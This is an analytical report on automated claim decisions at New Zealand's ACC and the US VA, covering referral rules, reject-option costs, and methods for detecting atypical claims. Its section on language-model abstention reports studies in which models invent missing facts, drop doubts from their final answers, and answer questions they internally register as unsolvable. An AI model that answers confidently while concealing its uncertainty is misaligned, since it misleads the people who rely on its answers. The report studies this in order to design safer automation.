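In the lowest tenth of the score range, seven of the 27 claims (26%) belonged to the group for rules, compared with 29 of 42 (69%) in the highest tenth. A very high score means the injury looked ordinary, so if ACC declined the claim anyway, the reason was often something the model didn't use.

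ACC's examples include a form without a signature, a diagnosis outside the provider's competence, and a person injured overseas who hadn't shown that they normally lived in New Zealand. A rule can check for each of these directly, whereas a better estimate of how often ACC accepts claims for broken bones wouldn't help detect a missing signature.

ACC built a model instead of relying on rules alone because a model is more useful when several facts each count a little. After studying the 119 true failures, ACC found no major improvements to make to the model, perhaps because the form didn't contain enough information to decide those claims correctly.

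The figure of 200 probably overstates what rules could have prevented. ACC left some claims out of the assessment for reasons that arose after acceptance. A provider might withdraw a claim to correct the form, a doctor might add a diagnosis that ACC then declined, or new evidence might show that the condition was unrelated to an accident. No check at registration could have caught these. ACC doesn't give a number for each reason, but withdrawn claims make up about 5% of all its declined claims. If the same share applied to the 329, about 16 of them would be withdrawn claims.

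ACC suggested that it could catch some of the later problems by running the system again whenever new information arrived. This would change when the checks happen, but it wouldn't require any new rules.

The review also included no claims sent to staff needlessly by the rules or the model, so it can't show whether ACC had too many rules.

### When the form is wrong

A rule can use only the information on the form. If a doctor enters a gradual wrist injury as a sprain and doesn't mention the patient's job, no gradual-process rule ACC writes will send the claim to staff.

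Much miscoding is probably accidental. Providers can submit diagnoses as SNOMED CT codes, but ACC's software can't store these, so ACC translates them into Read codes. If the translation fails, staff have to find an equivalent code. ACC asks providers to choose a code that matches the injury (*Using the right Read code*) and to name a specific injury, such as a sprain, instead of a symptom like pain (*Understanding cover lodgement and additional diagnosis*, 2026). Providers must also enter the diagnosis in the correct field, because a rule that checks that field can't find a diagnosis typed elsewhere.

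Staff sometimes have to choose codes that the software will accept. In the 2023 procedure, ACC warns them that codes beginning with Z, and the code T149, stop a claim from reaching the automated decision. If the provider reports no injury, staff must use the code TN8 instead. For a sensitive claim with a date problem, they change the accident date to the date of the consultation. The delay rule would then treat the claim as prompt, even if the abuse happened decades earlier, so ACC has to rely on the claim-type rule to refer it.

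Staff also use a workaround for the provider-competence check. The software runs this check before it finishes registering the claim, but staff can't fully resolve any problem it finds until registration is finished. They therefore enter a default provider number to get the claim registered. ACC tells staff who assess held claims to look for that number and deal with the original problem. If the system accepted such a claim automatically, nobody would assess it, so ACC would need another safeguard.

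People can also learn which answers avoid review. A provider who knows that "gradual" leads to delays might leave the word out, or choose a code for a sudden sprain. A claimant whose injury is 13 months old might give a later accident date. ACC's reviews from 2019 and 2020 don't report any deliberate miscoding, but the weekly checkers couldn't easily detect it because they use the same form as the software.

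Miscoding could also make a provider's later claims more likely to pass. One of the model's features is the provider's past acceptance rate, which ACC updates regularly, and each miscoded claim that the system accepts raises that rate slightly.

ACC could look for signs of gaming in its data. An unusual number of claims dated just under 12 months after the injury would be suspicious. It would also be suspicious if claims under a newly excluded code fell and claims under a similar code rose by the same amount. Honest providers might also switch codes after reading new guidance, so ACC would still have to compare a sample of claims with the patients' medical notes.

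### Wrong payments and defective letters

VA's automated processing of death benefits shows what can go wrong when software decides claims by written rules alone. VA pays a monthly benefit to survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their military service. The software extracts data from the death certificate and the application, then applies its rules to either grant the benefit or send the claim to staff. When it grants a claim, the whole process from application to payment can happen without human involvement.

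VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined grants from September 2023 to August 2024. The inspectors sampled 80 decisions in which high blood pressure was a cause of death and 80 in which it wasn't. They used these samples to estimate the number of problems among roughly 8,100 decisions.

| Problem | Sampled decisions affected (of 160) | Estimate for all decisions |
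|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | 9 | 418 |
| Decision didn't list the evidence properly | 160 | 8,119 |
| Decision lacked the long explanation then required | 159 | 8,107 |
| Letter omitted findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | 7,166 |
| Internal summary was in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 |

Nearly every decision had a legal or procedural defect, but the evidence supported granting the benefit in most cases. Payment errors are a separate and much smaller problem. Because the sample contained only nine payment errors, VA OIG reports the lower limit at 90% confidence, which is at least 190 errors. It also uses the lower limit for improper payments, reporting at least $2.7 million, while its central estimate is $6.7 million.

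Only some of the payment errors were wrong grants. In some cases the software granted a benefit for a death unrelated to military service, or didn't verify that the claimant was eligible. In others it set the wrong start date or left out an extra payment for a surviving spouse who needed a caregiver. VA OIG combines all of these in one total, which includes both underpayments and overpayments.

The defective letters had a different cause, which was that the software repeatedly made the same omissions. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, and the letters usually referred survivors to a general attachment instead of stating what VA had found in their favour. Such findings normally bind VA in later decisions, so survivors have good reason to want them in writing. VA could correct most of the omissions by changing how it generates the documents, which would cost less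 than sending more claims to staff.

Some of the procedural defects hardly matter to survivors. The summary in the wrong order is an internal document. VA staff had often used a shorter explanation than the required one, and VA removed the requirement for a long explanation in March 2025, after the inspectors had presented their early findings.

VA's quality checks were unlikely to find the defective letters, because the checklist for automated decisions mostly covered whether the software had extracted the data, followed its rules and reached the right result. An analyst had reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, but VA closed the report that month without changing anything. The inspectors found similar errors in 20 more decisions from September and October 2025.

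VA disputed parts of the review, maintaining that its automated decisions met all legal requirements because the law doesn't set a minimum number of favourable findings or specify which document must contain them. This doesn't seem to answer the complaint that the letters included a general attachment instead of the actual findings, and VA's own pension staff had agreed with the inspectors on that point. VA also objected to any suggestion that automated and manual decisions need identical checklists, since manual checks look for inconsistencies between people. VA OIG replied that it wanted the checks to be equally thorough, but they could differ.

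Another dispute concerned a 2022 law that required VA to tell Congress how it would follow certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". VA's lawyers considered these principles aspirational, not binding. VA nevertheless agreed to revise its checklist, and it aimed to improve the decisions and letters on a new platform by October 2026.

Finally, VA objected that the inspectors hadn't explained why they considered claims involving high blood pressure more prone to error. VA OIG answered that it had reached no such conclusion. Early testing had suggested a higher risk, so the inspectors sampled more of these claims to check.

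Each sampled decision involving high blood pressure represented about 12.5 decisions, and each of the others represented about 89. The published estimate of 418 payment errors fits five errors in the first sample and four in the second, because 5 × 12.5 + 4 × 89 is about 418. Those counts would give error rates of about 6.3% and 5%, which are too close to distinguish with samples of 80.

If VA had responded to the early testing by excluding high blood pressure claims from automation, it would have sent about 1,000 more claims a year to staff. By these estimates, the rule would have caught only about 63 of the 418 payment errors (15%), and about 94% of the referred claims would have had no payment error.

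## Letting the system recognise cases it cannot judge

A written rule, such as one that excludes claims involving high blood pressure from automated decisions, treats every claim it covers alike. A system can instead estimate how likely its decision on each claim is to be wrong, and refer the claim only if that risk justifies the cost of a review.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the system would accept a claim, the probability that this is a mistake is *p*, and a mistake costs *C*. The expected cost of accepting is *pC*. A review costs *c* in staff time, and if reviewers get a share *r* of claims wrong, the expected cost of referral is *c* + *rC*. Referral is cheaper when

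*pC* > *c* + *rC*

Dividing both sides by *C* gives the rule:

*p* > *c*/*C* + *r*

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best possible rule of this kind for pattern-recognition machines. Computer scientists call it the reject option, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version. That version assigns a single cost to declining to judge a case, which the formula above splits into the cost of the reviewer's time and the cost of the reviewer's mistakes.

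If a false acceptance costs $2,000, a review costs $20 and reviewers never err, the risk limit for automatic acceptance is 20/2,000, or 1%. Accepting a claim with a 1.5% risk costs $30 on average, so a $20 review is worthwhile. But if reviewers get 2% of claims wrong, their mistakes add an average of $40 to each review and the limit rises to 3%. Reviewing the same claim then costs $60, twice as much as accepting it automatically.

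The formula simplifies by treating all mistakes as equally serious. A reviewer can wrongly decline a claim, which ACC's system can't do, and most of the harm from that mistake falls on the claimant.

The limit also depends on the size of the claim. With perfect reviewers, it is 10% for a $200 mistake and 0.04% for a $50,000 one. ACC follows this logic when it accepts cheap claims that fall just under the threshold, but it doesn't raise the threshold for expensive claims. A limit of 0.04% would require a score of 99.96%, and only a tenth of the diagnoses in ACC's tests scored above 99.91%.

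### ACC's test results, one tenth at a time

ACC tested its model at nine thresholds. Subtracting each result from the next shows how many later declines each extra tenth of automation added.

| Automation rate | Threshold | Later declined in this tenth | Error rate in this tenth | Error rate for all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.91% | 2 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 99.87% | 11 | 0.09% | 0.05% |
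| 30% | 99.83% | 11 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 40% | 99.78% | 18 | 0.14% | 0.08% |
| 50% | 99.71% | 18 | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| 60% | 99.60% | 27 | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| 70% | 99.43% | 45 | 0.35% | 0.15% |
| 80% | 99.09% | 86 | 0.67% | 0.21% |
| 90% | 97.73% | 191 | 1.49% | 0.35% |

The error rate in each successive tenth of diagnoses stays nearly flat up to an automation rate of 50% and then climbs more and more steeply. ACC later declined two of the 12,840 diagnoses with the highest scores, compared with 191 of the 12,840 that it would add by going from 80% to 90%.

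Whether to review the last tenth depends on that tenth's own error rate. An insurer that looked only at the 0.35% in the last column, well under the 1% limit, might accept everything in the table. Reviewing the last tenth at $20 per claim would cost $256,800 and could prevent up to $382,000 in mistakes. Reviewing the tenth before it would cost the same and prevent at most $172,000. If reviewers erred 2% of the time, they would make about 257 mistakes in the last tenth, more than the 191 they were meant to prevent.

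A review at registration can prevent only mistakes that someone could spot at the time. ACC attributes most of the later declines to information that arrived after registration, such as a changed diagnosis, and only a small percentage to errors by the model. At these prices, the review would pay for itself only if staff caught at least 129 of the 191, or about two-thirds.

ACC's own expert review suggests a higher share of real errors than "a small percentage". In every tenth of the score range, at least 19% of the apparent errors were true failures of the model, and in the lowest tenth 20 out of 27 (74%) were. If that 74% applied here, staff could catch about 141 of the 191, just enough to justify their review. But the estimate is based on only 27 claims, so the actual number could easily be too low to justify it.

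The table also gives evidence on whether ACC corrected its scores after raising the share of declined claims in the modelling data. Scores between 97.73% and 99.09% imply between 117 and 291 declines among 12,840 diagnoses. If the scores were uncorrected, they would be too pessimistic, and the true number of declines would be between 28 and 70. The actual number was 191, which suggests that ACC corrected the scores, assuming the test data had the normal mix of claims.

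Chow showed that an optimal system's error rate can be calculated from how often it rejects cases at each threshold, without checking its decisions. This works only if the probabilities it uses are correct, and *On discriminative learning of prediction uncertainty* notes that the true probabilities are usually unavailable. ACC's scores seem close to the truth on average, but that is weak evidence that they are accurate for rare diagnoses.

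### Confident and wrong

A model's score can be most extreme where the model has the least data. Suppose an insurer finds that people who see a doctor soon after an accident usually have valid claims, and builds a model in which *d* is the number of days between the two:

*s* = 3 − 0.1*d*

A visit on the day of the accident gives a 95% probability of acceptance, and a visit 20 days later gives 73%. If someone types the wrong year and the visit appears to fall 365 days before the accident, the total is 39.5 and the estimated risk of error is less than one in a hundred thousand trillion. The reject option would accept this claim before any other, although the dates on the form are impossible.

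The model learned a reasonable pattern from visits between 0 and perhaps 60 days after the accident, but its formula extends that pattern in a straight line to values that no past claim had.

Many neural networks also give high-confidence answers for inputs far from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for ReLU networks, a very common type. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores change linearly with the input. An input that moves away from the data in almost any direction eventually enters a region that extends indefinitely. As it moves further into that region, one answer's score increasingly exceeds the others, and the probability assigned to that answer approaches 100%.

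Hein and colleagues conclude that a reject option based on the score can't detect these inputs. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because an input far enough from the training data still gets a high score under any fixed scale. They also proved that a different design, the radial basis function network, handles such inputs much better. It scores a case by its similarity to stored examples, and when a case is far from all of them, it gives every answer nearly the same probability.

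The proof for ReLU networks requires inputs that can grow without limit. Image pixels and most fields on a claim form are bounded, so the theorem doesn't directly show that a claims model would fail this way. Hein and colleagues nevertheless reduced overconfidence on unrelated images by training networks to be unsure about random noise, and accuracy on the original task stayed similar. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds a "none of these" answer, which receives most of the probability when an input is far from the training data.

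ACC's model avoids straight-line extrapolation because it looks up a separate weight for each value of a feature. But an unfamiliar combination of familiar items can still add up to a high score, as with the two strained wrists.

### Distance from past claims

Since a score can't reliably reveal that a claim is unfamiliar, a system can check this separately. Computer scientists call the check out-of-distribution detection, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats it together with several closely related problems. A version based on distance has four steps:

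1. Turn each claim into a list of numbers on a common scale.
2. Measure how far each past claim lies from the average, or from its nearest neighbours.
3. Choose a cut-off that 99% of past claims fall within.
4. Refer any new claim that lies beyond it.

Suppose people who sprain an ankle are 35 years old on average, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and take five days off work, with a standard deviation of three. A 38-year-old whose doctor prescribes 35 days off is 0.2 standard deviations from the average age and 10 from the average time off. The combined distance is about 10. If 99% of past claims lie within a distance of 4, the system refers this claim, whatever its score.

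A density-based version estimates how probable the whole form is. If 5% of claims are for sprained ankles and one in 100,000 of those happened in bed, a form with both has a density of one in two million. The system refers claims whose density is too low.

Density can't separate suspicious claims from harmless rare ones. A diagnosis that appears on one claim in two million, with its usual cause, has about the same density as the ankle sprained in bed. Longer accident descriptions also tend to have lower densities because they contain more words. Density models can fail in the opposite direction too, and Hein and colleagues cite research in which such models gave high densities to inputs unlike their training data.

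The results depend heavily on the numbers in the first step. If those numbers don't include the cause of the accident, the claim for the ankle sprained in bed looks ordinary.

False alarms are a practical problem because unfamiliar claims are rare. Suppose 50 of the 45,000 claims that arrive in a week are unfamiliar in a way that matters, and the detector catches 40 of them. If it also flags 1% of ordinary claims, it sends staff about 450 of those, so only about 8% of its referrals are the unfamiliar claims it was meant to catch.

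### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to build several models, each from a different random sample of past claims, and refer any claim on which they disagree. For a common sprain, five models might give probabilities of 98%, 99%, 98%, 97% and 99%. For a diagnosis with few past claims, each sample contains different examples, and the models might give 99%, 62%, 91%, 35% and 88%. The spread shows how much the prediction depends on which claims were in the sample.

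The models can also all be wrong together. If five insurers' models had slopes between −0.08 and −0.12 in the example of the mistyped year, all five would give nearly certain predictions for the impossible form. Hein and colleagues similarly cite evidence that methods such as ensembles are useful on familiar data but can't be relied on to detect unfamiliar inputs.

Language models allow a version that needs fewer resources, because the same model can answer twice. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., 2026) tested this on 4,326 factual questions. Each model gave two independent answers, judged whether they were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The table shows the results. The wrong-answer rates are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

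| Model | Right, without the check | Wrong, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

GPT-5 abstained on 37 more of every 100 questions, which prevented 30 wrong answers and lost seven right ones. That would be an excellent trade-off for an insurer. But GPT-5 still answered 14% of the questions wrongly, having classified its two answers to each of them as consistent.

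### A guarantee that holds on average

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a list of plausible decisions, with a guarantee about how often the list contains the right one. Suppose ACC sets aside 999 past claims that the model wasn't trained on. For each claim, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct decision. If the model gave a claim a 97% probability of acceptance, the result is 0.03 if ACC rightly accepted the claim and 0.97 if it rightly declined it.

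ACC then sorts the 999 results from smallest to largest. For a 99% guarantee, it takes the result at position (999 + 1) × 0.99, which is the 990th. If that result is 0.60, the list for a new claim includes every decision the model gives a probability of at least 40%. If a claim has a 95% chance of acceptance, the list contains only "accept", so the system accepts the claim. At 55%, both "accept" and "decline" are on the list, so the claim goes to staff.

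At least 99% of lists are guaranteed to contain the right decision, even if the model is poor, because a poor model just produces more lists with two decisions. The guarantee depends on new claims coming from the same mix as the 999, so it no longer holds if that mix changes.

The 99% guarantee is an average over all claims, which is its main weakness for atypical cases. If a group of rare conditions makes up 0.5% of claims, the lists could be wrong for every claim in the group and for 0.5% of the others, and the system would still meet the guarantee. A 95% guarantee would be almost useless to ACC, because about 96% of its claims should be accepted and a system that accepted everything would meet it.

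ACC could calibrate each diagnosis separately, but it would again have too few past cases for some diagnoses. With 30 claims for a diagnosis, the required position is 31 × 0.99, which rounds up to 31, but there are only 30 results. The system can then keep the guarantee only by including both decisions, which sends every claim for that diagnosis to staff. To avoid this, a diagnosis needs at least 99 past claims for a 99% guarantee, or 19 for a 95% guarantee.

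In effect, the method produces its own frequency floor based on a chosen error rate. ACC's floor of 30 would be enough for 95% but much too low for 99%. The claims would also have to be ones the model hadn't already used, so the real requirement is higher.

### Choosing a reviewer

The reject option uses one error rate for all reviewers and all claims, while a system that learns to defer estimates separate rates. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites work from 2019 and 2020 in which models learned to abstain on the cases that human experts were more likely to get right.

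The organisation collects claims for which it knows both a reviewer's decision and the correct one. It uses these to build a second model, which predicts how likely that reviewer is to get a new claim wrong. The system then picks the option with the lowest expected cost. In an invented example, a mistake costs $2,000, a review by general staff costs $20 and a review by a specialist costs $60.

| Claim | Accept automatically | General staff | Specialist |
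|---|---|---|---|
| Groin hernia | 8% risk: $160 | 9% risk: $200 | 2% risk: $100 |
| Sprain with an odd date | 3% risk: $60 | 0.5% risk: $30 | 0.5% risk: $70 |

The hernia claim should go to a specialist. If none were available, accepting it unread would be better than sending it to general staff. The sprain claim should go to general staff, because a specialist is no better at checking a date.

ACC would have trouble collecting data on reviewers' errors. It mostly records the staff decision as the correct one, so every reviewer appears to make no errors. ACC would need independent experts to decide a sample of claims again. For a rare condition, no reviewer has decided enough claims for a reliable error rate, so the system would have to rely on something like the reviewer's record with similar injuries.

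### How referral can widen gaps

Jones and colleagues tested how different groups fare when a model refers its lowest-confidence cases. They used five datasets in which models were known to rely on misleading clues. In one, models had to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays and could use treatment tubes as a clue, much like the chest drains in the study of collapsed lungs.

On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models referred more cases, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy often gained much less. On a dataset of sentence pairs, when the automation rate fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to identify hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as referrals increased. Results on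 the other three datasets were mixed.

Suppose a model judges 60 of the 100 claims in some group correctly, but assigns very high confidence to 30 of its 40 errors because those claims contain a misleading clue. If a confidence threshold removes the 50 claims with the lowest confidence, and the model was right about 40 of those, the system decides 20 claims correctly and 30 incorrectly. Accuracy falls from 60% to 40%. Jones and colleagues found this pattern of confident errors in the groups where accuracy was lowest.

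The researchers also compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of right and wrong decisions but spread them across the groups at random. The real models did substantially worse on the group with the lowest accuracy. When the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any referral, referral improved accuracy for every group. This training requires someone to identify the groups in advance, which is often the difficult step with rare conditions.

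ACC's bias tests couldn't have detected such a gap. They compared average results by ethnicity, for example 97.5% for Māori and 98.2% for Asian claimants, but the published figures omit the share of accepted claims in each group that ACC later declined.

### Asking a language model to abstain

A language model can refer a case by answering "I don't know", but tests from 2025 and 2026 show that many models answer when they shouldn't. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some were maths and science problems with everything except the final question deleted. On one set of medical questions, the models almost never abstained when they should have.

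Larger models were hardly better at abstaining from questions they couldn't answer. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made the models more accurate on answerable questions but lowered their rate of correct abstention by 24% on average. They often invented the missing facts. Their written reasoning often included doubts that didn't appear in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally represent that a problem can't be solved but answer it anyway. Instructions describing when to abstain helped but didn't make the models reliable.

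These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones have shown the same tendency. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models on 6,069 instructions for robots, each with a picture. The models declined to act 41.3% of the time when the object named in the instruction wasn't in the picture, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could have meant more than one object. A claim for an injured knee is ambiguous in the same way if it doesn't say which knee. Within the GPT-5.4 family, models again declined less often when they reasoned more.

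Unfamiliar terms are a closer match to rare diagnoses. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 terms and names, such as "hemophilia lymphoma", by recombining parts of real ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly treated invented terms as real about 6% of the time when asked whether they existed, and 42% of the time when asked what they meant. Asking whether the insurer covers a condition also presupposes that the condition exists.

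Models that abstained more often on invented medical terms also tended to abstain more often on rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the correlation between the two was 0.78, compared with 0.31 between invented and common terms. The rare terms matter more to an insurer, which can catch invented diseases by checking diagnoses against its code list. Medical training didn't reliably make models abstain. One medical model answered questions about invented terms 47% of the time, against 90% for the general model it came from, but another answered them 76% of the time, up from 67% before medical training.

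How well a system recognises cases it cannot judge depends heavily on the choice of model. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models invented names of microbes and told them they could answer "NA". The models made up an answer 33.6% of the time overall, but the rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for a small Llama model.

An insurer could try to set its reject option in the instructions, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is 99% sure. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models with stated thresholds of up to 90%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they would have scored better by never answering. The example with a $2,000 mistake and a $20 review needs a threshold of 99%, which is stricter than any in that test.

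Smaller models barely responded to the confidence threshold they were given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Wording also mattered in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which tested 20 wordings of a single instruction. Only 13 produced more than 80% abstention at a threshold of 100%, where a model should almost always abstain.

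Applying the threshold outside the model seems safer. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, adjusted the probability using questions with known answers, and used ordinary code to accept or reject the answer. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 4% at 90%. But when Moon fitted the adjustment to one set of trivia questions and applied it to another that deliberately included obscure subjects, the results at the 75% threshold were worse than never answering. An insurer that calibrated a model on ordinary claims and used it on rare ones would run the same risk.

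Training can also make abstention more common. The model in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) learned to answer "I don't know", and does so both when a question has no answer and when it is too hard for the model. An insurer should refer both kinds of claim, but would want to know which is which. If information is missing, someone has to call the claimant, whereas a claim that is too hard for the model may need only an experienced reader.

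### Three claims compared

The table shows what each method would probably do with three invented claims. The first has a diagnosis code that appears in only 12 past claims. The second lists frostbite and heatstroke from the same accident, and each diagnosis appears in thousands of past claims. The third is for a sprained ankle that, according to the form, happened while the person was asleep.

| Method | Rare code | Frostbite with heatstroke | Ankle sprained while asleep |
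|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Refer, if there is a frequency floor | Accept, unless someone listed the pair | Accept, unless "asleep" is a keyword |
| Score and threshold | Depends on the default weight | Accept, if each diagnosis scores well | Accept |
| Distance or density | Refer | Refer, if it compares combinations | Refer, if it includes the cause |
| Disagreement between models | Probably refer | Accept, if all score diagnoses separately | Accept, if none uses the description |
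| Conformal prediction for each diagnosis, at 99% | Refer | Accept | Accept |
| Language model that reads the form | Uncertain | Probably refer | Probably refer |

A written frequency floor works as well as anything else for the rare code and is much easier to explain to the claimant. Learning to defer could help by choosing the right reviewer, if any reviewer has enough experience of the condition.

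A density check is most useful for frostbite with heatstroke, though it would also refer harmless pairs like the cut finger and bruised knee. The sleeping claimant is the hardest case for conventional methods, because the code is among the safest ACC has and the only warning is in the free text. A language model could probably detect the problem if asked directly whether the accident explains the injury. If the question is worded as though the accident were already accepted, the tests of invented terms suggest that the model might accept it too.

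An insurer could add any of these methods to its existing rules as one more reason to refer a claim to staff. A method that can only refer claims can't cause a false acceptance, so its drawback is the extra work for staff. If ACC accepts about 38,000 claims a week automatically, a detector that flags 1% of them would add 380 reviews a week. At $20 each, the reviews would cost $7,600, so the detector would have to prevent about four $2,000 mistakes a week to cover them.

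At the error rate from ACC's weekly checks, the system would make only about seven such mistakes a week in total, so the detector would have to catch more than half of them. But if those checks covered only claims just above the threshold, the rate leaves out the confident errors this kind of detector is meant to find. ACC could run a detector for a few weeks without letting it hold any claims, and have its checkers read the claims it flags.

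## How exclusion lists grow and shrink

The set of claims an insurer excludes as atypical soon changes, whatever method it uses to identify them. Staff find mistakes, laws change, and the insurer accumulates claims data on diagnoses that were once rare.

### From a mistake to a rule

Insurers usually add a rule after an audit, a complaint or a change in the law reveals a failure. A subject expert then has to define which claims the failure affects. Analysts run the proposed rule on past claims to see how many it would have held and how many of those the insurer eventually declined. If the results look acceptable, the insurer releases the rule and later checks whether its results match those of the test.

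The fullest published record of these steps at ACC concerns accident coding, not referral. Monitoring showed that the Accident Description Service was distorting injury-prevention statistics. In March 2019, analysts began revising 31 of its 229 models, mostly by adding or removing words. They ran the new versions on claims going back to the launch in September 2018 and found that the software could still code 96% of them without help. They also consulted the departments that used the data, which wanted the change as soon as practical. ACC released the new models in early July and planned to check that the mix of codes shifted as the test had predicted.

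The changes that affect referral are smaller. ACC took the word "yawn" from an audit it ran before the launch. It wanted to catch injuries from bodily functions, but the software can only look for words. "Yawn" would not catch a claim for a back strained by sneezing, so ACC needed several such terms.

In 2020, ACC removed some general mouth-injury codes from its dental rule and added some specific dental ones. A general code probably covers many cut lips that don't need a dental specialist, so removing it should reduce wrong referrals. Adding specific codes should mean fewer missed dental claims. ACC also planned to widen its rule for self-inflicted injuries, in 2021 at the earliest, to catch more possible cases at registration.

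Each release should leave the old version intact so that analysts can run both on the same claims. VA couldn't make this comparison after it lost its calculator's earlier rules.

An exclusion list is likely to grow unless someone deliberately removes rules, because a false acceptance gives people a reason to add one, while a needless referral rarely leads to a complaint. At ACC, workload created pressure to refer fewer claims. The system started in 2018 with a threshold that accepted only 70% of non-specialist claims, and the other 30% put the cover teams under considerable strain. ACC lowered the threshold after four weeks and again in early 2019, when the acceptance rate reached 90%.

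By December 2020, after the changes around the lockdown, the target was 95%. There was still a desire for fewer referrals, but the analysts advised against lowering the probability threshold further. ACC could instead accept more of the marginal claims by raising the limit on their predicted cost, though more expensive claims would then avoid referral. Lowering a threshold releases many kinds of claim at once without anyone having to decide which ones.

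### Why analysts preferred rules to weights

ACC's claim-type rules cover only specialist claims. In 2019, its analysts suggested building similar rules for ordinary injuries. They considered this less risky than changing some of the probability model's many thousands of weights by hand. Rules were also far quicker and easier to update.

Suppose the model keeps accepting neck strains caused by yawning, and ACC gives the word "yawn" a weight of −3. A claim with a total of 7 drops to 4, which is still a 98.2% probability of acceptance and above the 97.73% threshold. A weight of −10 would hold the claim, but because the model adds the same weight whatever the diagnosis, it would also hold a claim from someone who yawned, missed a step and broke an ankle. A rule can avoid this by requiring both the word and a neck-strain code.

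The effect of a weight also depends on the threshold, whereas a referral rule sends the same claims to staff at any threshold. In the earlier example, a suspicious word lowered John's probability to 96.4%, which sent his claim to staff. If ACC lowered the threshold to 96%, the system would accept the claim with the same weight. ACC lowered its threshold several times in the first two years, so its warning words from 2018 probably send fewer claims to staff than they once did.

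Rules are also easier to undo. If ACC deletes one, the system goes back to exactly what it did before. Analysts can lose a hand-set weight if they re-estimate the model from new data and forget to put it back.

ACC's 2020 review repeats the suggestion, so ACC apparently hadn't built the new rules by then. The analysts also hoped that such rules, with better text-analysis software, could catch accidents too slight to explain the injury.

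### Waiting for thirty claims

A list can shrink without anyone editing it, as diagnoses build up enough claims to pass the frequency floor. In 2018, ACC planned to refresh the diagnosis weights regularly, so a diagnosis that passed the floor would presumably get an ordinary weight at the next refresh. ACC gives no example of a diagnosis leaving the list this way.

How quickly an exclusion list shrinks depends on how much history each refresh uses. A diagnosis with four claims a year would have 28 claims in ACC's data from 2010 to 2016. If ACC adds 2017 and keeps the earlier years, the diagnosis reaches 32 claims and passes the threshold of 30. If ACC drops 2010 to keep a seven-year window, the diagnosis stays at 28 and may never pass. With a growing record, even a diagnosis with one claim a year would qualify after 30 years, based partly on very old decisions.

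No one has to review a diagnosis when it crosses the threshold, which seems unwise. A short expert review at that point would distinguish the traumatic amputations from the conditions that passed by chance.

Experts can also add conditions to a list before there is enough data on them. The US Social Security Administration keeps a list called Compassionate Allowances, which covers diseases so severe that a confirmed diagnosis nearly always qualifies the person for disability benefits. Many are rare cancers or rare childhood disorders. The agency's software searches new applications for these diseases and moves matching applications to the front of the queue. Staff then confirm the diagnosis and decide the claim. The list began in 2008 with 50 conditions and had 300 by August 2025. The agency takes suggestions from the public and advice from medical experts, and it can add a disease without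 first having 30 past claims for it.

ACC couldn't copy the Social Security list, because it has to know what caused an injury as well as how severe it is. But it could exempt a few rare diagnoses from the floor if their names already include the cause. The drawback, as with any eligibility list, is that similar cases can be left out. For example, someone with an equally severe disease that isn't on the Social Security list waits in the ordinary queue.

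### Records that repeat the model's decisions

While a diagnosis is below the floor, staff decide every claim for it. After its release, the system accepts most of the claims and few people look at them. The record keeps growing, but much of what is added is the system's own decisions.

Suppose staff should decline 10% of claims for a diagnosis in the long run, but by chance they have accepted all 30 so far. ACC takes the diagnosis off the exclusion list, and the system accepts the next 70 claims. About seven of those acceptances are wrong, but nobody notices. The table uses the formulas from the discussion of rare conditions, with the same invented value of 50 for *m*.

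| | At release | After 70 automatic acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptances on record | 30 of 30 | 100 of 100 |
| Decisions by staff | 30 | 30 |
| Apparent upper limit on the decline rate | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| Adjusted acceptance rate | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| True decline rate | 10% | 10% |

The diagnosis now looks about three times as safe, even though there is no new evidence. At the next refresh, its weight rises and the system accepts it more readily. After 300 acceptances, the adjusted rate would be 99.4%. ACC's weekly checks make this worse if they cover only claims just above the threshold, because the rising score moves the diagnosis out of the checked range.

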